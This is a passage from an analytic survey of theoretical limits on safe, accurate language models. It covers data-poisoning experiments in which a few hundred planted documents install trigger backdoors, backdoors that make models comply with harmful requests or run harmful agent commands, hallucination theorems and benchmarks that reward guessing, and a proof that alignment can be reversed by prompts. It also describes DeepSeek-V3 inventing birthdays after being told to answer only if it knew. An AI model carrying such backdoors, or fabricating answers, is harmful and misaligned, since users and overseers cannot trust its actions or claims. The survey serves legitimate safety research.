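Hoang offers only an informal argument for neural networks. The gradient of one example can vary in as many directions as there are possible labels. This makes honest examples more informative and multiplies the threshold by the number of labels. For a language model, the labels are the tokens it chooses among, perhaps 150,000 of them. If the constant of 169 stayed the same, the threshold at one fabricated example per 100 would rise from 1.7 million to about 250 billion parameters. Hoang expects the true threshold for neural networks to be higher than such arguments suggest, because the networks'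 gradients do not point evenly in all directions.

Experiments on linear models support the general warning. Hoang trained them with other robust averaging rules while an attacker sent false gradients. Adding parameters first reduced the error, then increased it until the trained model was worse than an untrained one. Two attackers among 5,000 honest examples seriously damaged one of the defended regressions. Classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing showed the same pattern when at most 1% of the data was bad. These models are much simpler than language models, but they show that a larger model can be less accurate than a smaller one under attack, even if it would be more accurate without the attack.

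### The experiments with 250 documents

Earlier experiments on poisoning during pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of documents instead.

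Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data, for eight combinations of model and dataset size. In separate runs, they added 100, 250 and 500 fabricated documents at random points in the data for each combination. They did every run three times, producing 72 models.

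The fabricated documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 makes the text noticeably worse. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of fabricated documents.

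In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many fabricated examples the model had seen. The model needed more examples when many of them were packed into the same training step. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

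They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In the formula they fitted to these runs, a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number of fabricated examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. They caution that many other formulas would fit the same data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar threshold of about 50 examples for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

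These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models. The biggest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues tested 40 tokens per parameter, but only on their two smallest models. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues use as an example was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

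### Why the number can matter more than the share

Theorems based on the share of bad data predict that clean data will dilute an attack. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' bound, the minimum error shrinks in proportion to the dishonest share. Hoang's condition requires 13H/√D fabricated examples, where H is the number of honest examples and D is the number of model parameters. If each token counted as an example, this would be 6.4 million fabricated tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 30 million for the 13-billion-parameter one. In the experiments, 420,000 fabricated tokens were enough for both models.

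The experiments are consistent with these theorems, which concern the error in the overall average or control of every parameter, whereas a backdoor changes the model's behaviour only after a trigger. The fabricated documents supply all the evidence about what follows that trigger, and adding clean data doesn't change that.

On this account, a model should need some minimum number of examples to learn the association, and that number need not grow with the dataset. The account is incomplete because all contexts share the same parameters, so training on clean text can weaken a backdoor even if the text never contains the trigger.

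A model can also meet any bound on average error and still contain a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one request in a million and the model then fails completely, the average error rate rises by only 0.0001 percentage points. A guarantee that poisoning adds at most 0.1 percentage points would still permit complete failure on any kind of request that makes up less than 0.1% of use. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary text, a test on ordinary text will not detect any errors the backdoor causes.

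Average performance does depend on the share of bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on clean text mixed with random poison and measured the rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and training stage. They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with ε around a well-defined best model, a should generally be 2, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the rise to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples with unusually large influence. Both C and a increased with model size. They used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies because they wanted to degrade the whole model.

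The number of fabricated examples may also matter for ordinary claims without a trigger. Graf and colleagues report their results by share of training data, but they trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens is easy to calculate. The last column shows how much the planted text shifted the model's preference before fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift in preference |
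|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The 65-million- and 709-million-parameter models shifted by similar amounts when they saw similar numbers of planted tokens, although those tokens' share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. This does not prove that only the number of planted tokens matters, because larger models may learn more from each example, which would partly offset dilution. It does suggest that Souly and colleagues' finding is not limited to strange trigger phrases.

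The amount of clean data can still matter. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted behaviour was to answer a person called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B showed the behaviour after fine-tuning on 500 fabricated examples but not on 400. The minimum number of fabricated examples appeared to depend on the batch size, which is the number of examples in each training step. The behaviour became weaker when more clean data reduced the average to less than one fabricated example per batch. An average of at least one per batch cannot be a general requirement, since most batches in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs must have contained no fabricated documents.

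In *Homeopathic Learning*, Qwen3-8B showed the planted behaviour at most 4% of the time after training on 100,000 fabricated examples alone, but mixing in clean examples made it more frequent. A developer therefore can't assume that adding clean data will weaken poisoning, though it sometimes may.

### From gibberish to harmful behaviour

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could detect it in a base model, which has had no training on how to respond to users. A base model will often continue a harmful request, so researchers can't observe the effect of a backdoor that disables refusals until the model has learned to refuse. Gibberish is also easy to learn, because the model only has to stop producing sensible text, whereas a useful attack may require it to choose a particular harmful action and carry it out competently.

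*The 'Sure' Trap* shows that a backdoor can work without producing a harmful answer. Its fabricated examples answered harmful requests with only the word "Sure". After training on them, GPT-3.5-turbo almost always wrote "Sure" when the trigger appeared, but then stopped. The Llama models went on to comply with the requests.

A planted behaviour also has to survive later training. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, the backdoor faded slowly, and how fast depended on how they had distributed the fabricated examples. They then imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut its success rate to below 30%. The test favoured the defender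 because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. They also cite conflicting results from other groups. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived safety training but that backdoors for harmful answers mostly did not, while Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning lasted better in larger models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous planted behaviour, running a harmful command when a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The attacker could influence only the pretraining data. All later training was clean, including safety examples and practice on computer tasks.

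The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary file path. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if at least one contained the command. The average success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. In a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, its success rate was only 10.5%, even with 32 attempts.

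The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. At 4 billion parameters, poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. High accuracy therefore gives no assurance of safety, but this result doesn't show that accuracy makes safety impossible.

A share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents in this experiment. With 250 documents, the success rate after full training was zero for all five models Hu and colleagues tested. The next table gives the success rates for the rare trigger by number of documents.

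| Parameters | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Each figure comes from a single model, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely, so the irregular pattern means little. The zeros are more informative, because the same number of documents had been enough to make base models produce gibberish. Here the harmful action had to survive further training. Hu and colleagues did find some successes with 2,500 documents, which made up 0.0005% of the largest model's data.

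The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models retained more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but less of the planted company preference in Graf and colleagues'. This may be because a preference between companies affects ordinary answers, which clean fine-tuning reshapes, while a backdoor acts only when triggered, in situations the fine-tuning data hardly cover. Neither study tested this explanation or trained a model above 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how either effect would change in a far larger model.

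### What filters and verified sources can change

Souly and colleagues put the fabricated documents directly into the training data, and Hu and colleagues assumed theirs would reach it. Filtering would force an attacker to plant more documents, for example 25,000 to get 250 past a filter that removed 99% of them. But a filter may remove most planted text only because it removes most text of that kind. The filters in Graf and colleagues' test hardly distinguished between planted and original comments, passing 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

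Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. A false claim in normal prose survives because rewriting is meant to preserve a page's meaning. Hu and colleagues' fabricated documents also looked like ordinary text, so a filter has little to detect.

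Information about sources is more promising in principle, because it removes an assumption of the impossibility theorems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' proof assumes the training method has no information about which contributors are honest. Hoang's theorem applies to methods whose result does not depend on the order of the examples, so they can't treat an example differently because of its source. A developer who knows that some text is an anonymous comment can give it less weight or leave it out, as Graf and colleagues propose. They also propose comparing snapshots of a page to find recently added comments, but they have not measured how well either proposal works or how much it would reduce accuracy.

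Grouping data by contributor also prevents one person from counting many times. Hoang conjectures that if each honest contributor supplies m items, a linear model trained on grouped data would need about m times as many parameters before it could be taken over. With 1,000 items each and one dishonest contributor per 100 honest ones, the threshold would rise from 1.7 million to about 1.7 billion parameters. The conjecture assumes that all honest contributors agree about the labels.

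The grouping protects a model only if an attacker can't open thousands of accounts, so contributors must be certified, for example through the proof of personhood that El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend. But if a few hundred documents are enough for some backdoors, an attacker could recruit a few hundred real people. The developer would then have to limit the influence of groups as well as individuals.

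Differential privacy limits what any one contributor can do, but not what a group can do together. With ε = 2 for each person, the simplest calculation for 250 people allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to e⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to rule anything out.

A guarantee strict enough to cover 250 fabricated documents would also prevent the model from learning facts that only 250 honest people had written about. A guarantee that protects secrets known to several people has the same drawback. This conflict supports the weak reading of the impossibility claim for methods that see only the text and must treat all rare information alike. It does not establish the middle reading, because developers can also judge a document by its source and content. None of these studies measured how much accuracy a model loses when developers exclude unverified sources, which is the relevant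 drawback of that approach.

Developers can also limit what a corrupted model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments, restricting their permissions and asking a person to approve risky commands. Because these measures apply to an action regardless of its cause, the developer does not have to find the fabricated documents or know the trigger. They could stop an agent from running a harmful program without reducing the underlying model's accuracy. They would be much less useful against a planted preference for one aircraft manufacturer, because a biased recommendation can look the same as an honest one.

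## Whether an accurate model must state falsehoods

A model can state falsehoods because its training data was poisoned with them, but it can also do so after training only on true statements. Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a calibrated base model must state falsehoods even then. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies with which things occur. Since good calibration is one kind of accuracy, the theorem appears to support the strong reading of the impossibility claim, that safe and highly accurate models cannot exist.

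### Estimating what the training data leave out

Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's appear once each. We can use these statements to estimate the probability that the next one from the same source will concern somebody new. If we remove one of the ten at random and treat it as the next statement, it concerns somebody absent from the other nine in three cases out of ten, so the estimated probability is 30%.

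This probability is called the missing mass, and the method is the Good–Turing estimate:

missing mass ≈ (number of facts that appear exactly once) / (number of statements).

Ana, Ben and Chloe are 60% of the people in the data, but the estimate is 30% because it counts statements. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million independent statements, the estimate has a 99% chance of being within about 0.7 percentage points of the true value, however common or rare the individual facts are.

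The statements must be independent draws from the source, with duplicates left in. Removing the duplicates here would leave five statements that each appear once, which would raise the estimate to 100% even though the source had not changed.

### Why calibration leads to guessing

Kalai and Vempala make the conditions as favourable to the model as they can. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, and there is no prompt to mislead the model. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could infer the unseen ones from the training data. One example is a post saying who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. By contrast, the statement that 572 is less than 120,523 follows from a rule, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to get it wrong.

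In this argument, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with the same probability in real text. In the birthday example, about 30% of real statements concern people outside the training set, so a calibrated model must devote about 30% of its output to such people. It has no information about their dates of birth, so any date it gives has a 1/365 chance of being right. About 29.9% of its statements will therefore be false.

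The model need not make any mistakes about Ana, Ben and Chloe, because it may have memorised all three birthdays, as Feldman argues it should with rare examples. The facts that appear once in the training data are used only to estimate how many facts never appear there, and the errors are about those missing facts. Memorising the training data better therefore cannot bring the error rate below this minimum.

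The simplest form of the theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

Miscalibration is the distance between the model's probabilities and calibrated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. F is the number of facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods of the same kind, and n is the number of training documents. The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but Kalai and Vempala prove versions that relax this assumption.

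For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. That is too large for this form of the theorem to guarantee anything about birthdays. This form is meant for facts such as the lunches, where the false combinations of person, food, place and date vastly outnumber the true ones.

Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the share of facts seen once in the training data. The model repeats statements from that data most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It would be useless as a language model, but it shows that nobody can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate in general.

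The theorem predicts different rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunch should be false. Books and articles usually appear in many reference lists and catalogues, so few of them are missing from a large training set. The theorem therefore does not explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the titles, and that developers might fix the problem without making calibration worse.

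### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general result by comparing generation with an easier task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half the items in their test come from real text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. The result is

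err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text.

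The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the valid statements the classifier rejects make up a share q of real text, they make up q/2 of the test. The model must then give all rejected statements, valid or not, a total probability of at least q − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that can go to valid statements, since there are only |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

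Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions. The ratio then becomes the largest number of valid answers any question has, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know".

They give the example of a training set in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of birthday questions then concern people who are absent from the data, provided that people ask about each person as often as the text mentions them. For these questions, the classifier has no information. If it rejects every date, it is wrong about all the valid ones, which are 10% of the test. If it accepts every date, it is wrong about all the errors, which are another 10%. Either way err_iiv is at least about 0.1, so

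err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 2/364 − δ ≈ 0.195 − δ.

A well-calibrated base model should therefore give a wrong date at least 19.5% of the time. The full theorem subtracts a further (35 + 6 ln N)/√N to allow for chance in a training set of N examples. The guaranteed minimum is then 7.7% with a million examples and 18.0% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate with 100 million examples is at most about 20.1%, so the guaranteed minimum is close to what a calibrated model can achieve.

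These figures hold only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to make it small. If the accepted statements were more common in real text than the model's probabilities imply, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the training error, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. δ equals the slope of the training error under this kind of rescaling. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

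The inequality also covers errors that missing facts do not cause. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because its only context is "out of". If this sentence and the same one about a man are equally likely, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A better model does not make this mistake. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Such improvements would not help a model state a birthday that was absent from its training data.

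### What it costs to say "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates.

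This system does not contradict the inequality, because it is badly calibrated. Suppose a model has seen 80% of the birthday questions, answers those correctly, and says "I don't know" to the other 20%, whereas real text always gives a date. The model puts all its probability on the statements that the classifier accepts, but these make up only 80% of real text. δ is therefore 0.2, and the inequality's lower bound on the error rate falls below zero.

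The model loses hardly any correct answers by abstaining. If it guessed instead, it would get one unseen birthday in 365 right. Its share of correct answers would rise from 80% to 80.05%, and its share of false answers from zero to 19.95%. It would also be a better predictor of text, since real text contains those dates.

The theorem therefore supports the strong reading only if "highly accurate" means closely matching the probabilities of real text. A base model cannot do that and also avoid falsehoods about arbitrary facts. If accuracy means answering questions correctly, as most users would understand it, the theorem shows almost no conflict between accuracy and avoiding falsehoods.

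Abstaining loses more correct answers when a model has only partial knowledge. If it is 60% sure of each of 100 answers, abstaining avoids about 40 false statements but gives up about 60 correct ones. This supports the weak reading for any question with incomplete evidence. The theorem doesn't show how common such questions are, so it can't establish the middle reading, that the loss of accuracy is large.

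A developer must also get the model to detect when it lacks the information to answer. Both papers cite evidence that this is partly possible, because a model's internal activity and its answers to follow-up questions often indicate whether it invented a statement. Privacy guarantees add to this task, because a private model should also abstain on most facts that appear only once in its training data. The models that Ramesh and colleagues tested failed to do this.

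### Scoring that rewards guesses

If abstaining is easy, later training should have taught models to do it, but DeepSeek-V3 did not abstain in a test by Kalai and colleagues. They asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep hallucinating because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

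Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Both can answer 70 correctly without guessing, and their best guess on each of the other 30 is right one time in five. One model guesses on those 30 and gets 76 right and 24 wrong overall. The other abstains on them.

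| Points for a wrong answer | Model that always guesses | Model that abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 76 | 70 |
| −1 (threshold of 50%) | 52 | 70 |
| −9 (threshold of 90%) | −140 | 70 |

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such thresholds. They doubt that more hallucination tests would help much, because a developer who did well on those would still lose points on the other benchmarks. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

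This part of their argument is about incentives. The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in finished models it causes. If it is the main cause, the remaining falsehoods result more from developers' choices than from any mathematical limit.

### New statements and the range of valid ones

A model that says "I don't know" gives up calibration, but this is not enough to prevent hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) look for the simplest property that makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement not in its training data.

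Every hallucination is an innovation, meaning a statement that does not appear in the training data, because the training data contain only facts. Conversely, an innovation is a hallucination with high probability. Suppose there are at most K facts in total and |U| possible innovations, all equally likely to be true. Each is then true with a probability of at most K/|U|, so a model that produces one hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|.

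They also bound the rate. For any chosen failure probability γ greater than K/|U|, it holds with a probability of at least 1 − γ that

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γ|U|)).

If there are 365 unseen statements for every fact and γ is 5%, the hallucination rate is at least 94.5% of the innovation rate. A model that goes beyond its training data in 20% of its statements (an innovation rate of 20%) would therefore make false statements at least 18.9% of the time, whether or not it was calibrated. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows and eventually becomes vacuous, so it left open the possibility that a large enough training set would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala could rule this out only with an extra assumption, which Das and Srivastava do not need.

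The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to add can correctly produce a sum that nobody has written down, because the rule separates true sums from false ones. The same applies to a program that the model can run and test. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination while innovation continues. Their theorem therefore shows a risk in stating new arbitrary facts, but not in every new statement.

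Other theorists ask whether a system can avoid invalid statements without becoming too narrow. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) consider a generator that sees examples from an unknown language, here meaning a set of valid strings, and never receives feedback on its mistakes. Earlier work had shown that identifying the language from such examples is generally impossible. Das and Srivastava report that Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the generator can still reach a point after which it produces only new and valid strings.

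The difficulty is producing the full range of valid strings without producing invalid ones. Suppose the data so far are 8, 16, 24 and 40, and the unknown rule might be "multiples of 8", "multiples of 4" or "even numbers". A generator that produces only multiples of 8 is right under all three rules, but it misses three quarters of the valid numbers if the rule is "even numbers". One that produces all even numbers produces every valid number under all three rules, but three quarters of its output is invalid if the rule is "multiples of 8".

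More examples may settle this small case, but the conflict persists for broad classes of languages. According to Kalai and colleagues, the work of Kleinberg and Mullainathan and of Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) shows that any model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or misses some valid responses.

A system that abstains on unknown birthdays avoids falsehoods, but there are many true statements it will never make. This loss matters little for a chatbot that answers factual questions, because nobody needs it to be able to state every birthday in the world. It would matter more for a system meant to propose new hypotheses or designs.

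### Infinitely many errors with a negligible probability

A different argument for inevitability comes from computability theory. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design and training data. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly stronger version but disputes its practical importance.

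The method is a diagonal argument. Every language model is a computer program, so one can in principle arrange all possible models in an infinite list (model 1, model 2, and so on) and do the same for all possible inputs. One then defines the correct answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to input 2 as something other than the outputs of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong on input 5 and every later input, and the same reasoning applies to every other model.

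The "truth" in this proof is an artificial set of answers, chosen to contradict every possible program. Nothing suggests that the questions people ask have correct answers of this kind. The proof also has to assume that "I don't know" is not always an acceptable answer, because otherwise a program that said nothing else would never hallucinate. So the theorem shows that no program can answer every question correctly, but it does not show that a model must state falsehoods.

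Suzuki and colleagues object mainly to counting the inputs on which a model fails, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If input 1 comes up half the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, the inputs after the twentieth have a combined probability of about one in a million. A model could be wrong on all of them and users would hardly notice.

Some training method can provably make the probability of hallucination as small as desired for any set of correct answers and any distribution of questions, given enough correct training examples. The method in the proof memorises questions and answers. It returns the stored answer to any question it has seen and an empty reply to any other. With enough data, almost every question users ask has already appeared in the training data.

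The method needs a huge amount of data. Suppose that questions use a 27-character alphabet, all but 0.4% of them have at most 20 characters, and the target hallucination rate is below 1%. The paper's formula then requires about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. The paper acknowledges the size of this number and shows that, without further assumptions, no method could manage with much less. It does not recommend the method, and it suggests that future work should use the regularities of natural language, which would reduce the requirement.

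The positive theorem is therefore as remote from real systems as the negative one. It does achieve its limited purpose of showing that the diagonal argument cannot be why actual models hallucinate. It is also consistent with Kalai and Vempala's result, although the two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions. Memorising works once almost no questions are new, which means that the missing mass is close to zero, and Kalai and Vempala's minimum is then close to zero too. No realistic training set reaches that point for facts about things like lunches and birthdays, because there are always new ones.

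### Tests on small models

To test the relationship between rare facts, calibration and hallucination directly, researchers need to know every fact in the training data and how often it appears. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, created such data themselves. ("Monofacts" are facts that appear exactly once.)

Miao and Kearns first used bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. A false statement might combine a real film with the wrong director. They varied the share of statements that appeared only once from 0% to 100% by changing how often statements repeated. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with that share, from about 0% to about 50%.

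The hallucination rate changed in the direction the theorem predicts, but it was only about half the share of facts seen once. The theorem allows this gap because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose, from that share. When every statement appeared once and half the output was false, the models must have been miscalibrated by about 50 percentage points. The share of facts seen once is therefore a poor estimate of the hallucination rate unless the model's calibration is also known. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between models and datasets, and they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

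They then changed the model's calibration, without changing the share of facts seen only once, by giving extra weight to randomly chosen training statements. This made the model overconfident about those statements. In some cases, giving extra weight to 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate. The effect disappeared when they gave extra weight to all the statements, because the relative weights were then the same as before.

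They repeated the experiment by fine-tuning four small language models on invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. In one dataset, 27.65% of the facts appeared only once. During the last third of training on this dataset, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This reduced hallucinations by roughly 40% in T5-small, an older Google model. Its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

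The result was weaker for GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots. Repeating examples at the end of training increased its hallucinations. Repeating them at the start reduced hallucinations by 8 to 10%, and doing both had little or no effect.

These experiments support the claim that calibration and truthfulness can conflict, but weighting some facts more heavily is a crude way to give up calibration. The models wrote freely, so they could make fewer false statements by repeating those facts more often, a bias that Miao and Kearns warn about. This is another case of the conflict between validity and range. A model that abstained only on what it did not know would not need to favour some facts arbitrarily.

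The extra repetition also conflicts with deduplication, which protects privacy. Miao and Kearns question whether removing all duplicates is wise, since some repetition may reduce hallucination. A developer could perhaps repeat public facts and remove copies of private ones, but Miao and Kearns did not test this. They also note that too much repetition might harm a model's ability to learn general rules.

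Das and Srivastava also tested models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked a human judge and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. For every judge, the share of texts that failed closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about hallucination, because a text that could not be a review is incoherent rather than plausible and false.

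Nobody outside the companies can easily repeat such tests on the largest models. As Das and Srivastava point out, the training data of commercial models are rarely available, so outsiders cannot count the facts that appear once or check whether a statement is new. A developer who has the data could estimate δ by comparing how often training texts and generated texts exceed the probability threshold. Counting facts would be harder, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and Vempala concede that, for this reason, their measure of calibration is impractical to compute for many models.

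## Whether alignment and filtering can exclude every harmful answer

Fabricated training data can corrupt a model before its release, and anyone who can write a prompt can try to mislead it afterwards. Developers respond with alignment, here meaning further training that makes harmful answers less likely, and with filters, separate programs that block suspicious prompts or answers. According to several theorems, neither defence can exclude every harmful answer. The theorems rest on very different assumptions about the model, the filter and the people who write the prompts, and some are much weaker than their papers' titles suggest.

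### Behaviour made rarer but not removed

Alignment usually makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions some prompt will then bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

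P is the probability that the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the two components, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. A prompt s changes the weights according to Bayes' rule. The odds of the ill-behaved component become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose the ill-behaved component, P₋, starts with a weight α of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as probable under P₋ as under the well-behaved component, P₊. After six sentences, the two components have equal weight. After nine, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of P₋.

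For the general theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the ill-behaved component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt whatsoever. They also assume that each further sentence of the component's own text raises the logarithm of P₋/P₊ by more than β on average. Some prompt with a length of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences

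then brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Since the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only three sentences in the example.

Additional defences lengthen the prompt a user needs but don't change the conclusion. If the developer puts fixed instructions before every conversation, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies have the same effect, so a user needs more text in total than in a single prompt. A developer can also generate n answers and keep the best, which adds log(n)/β sentences to the required length. After nine sentences in the example, the well-behaved component produces about one answer in 1,000, so 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Three more sentences reduce that chance to 0.1%.

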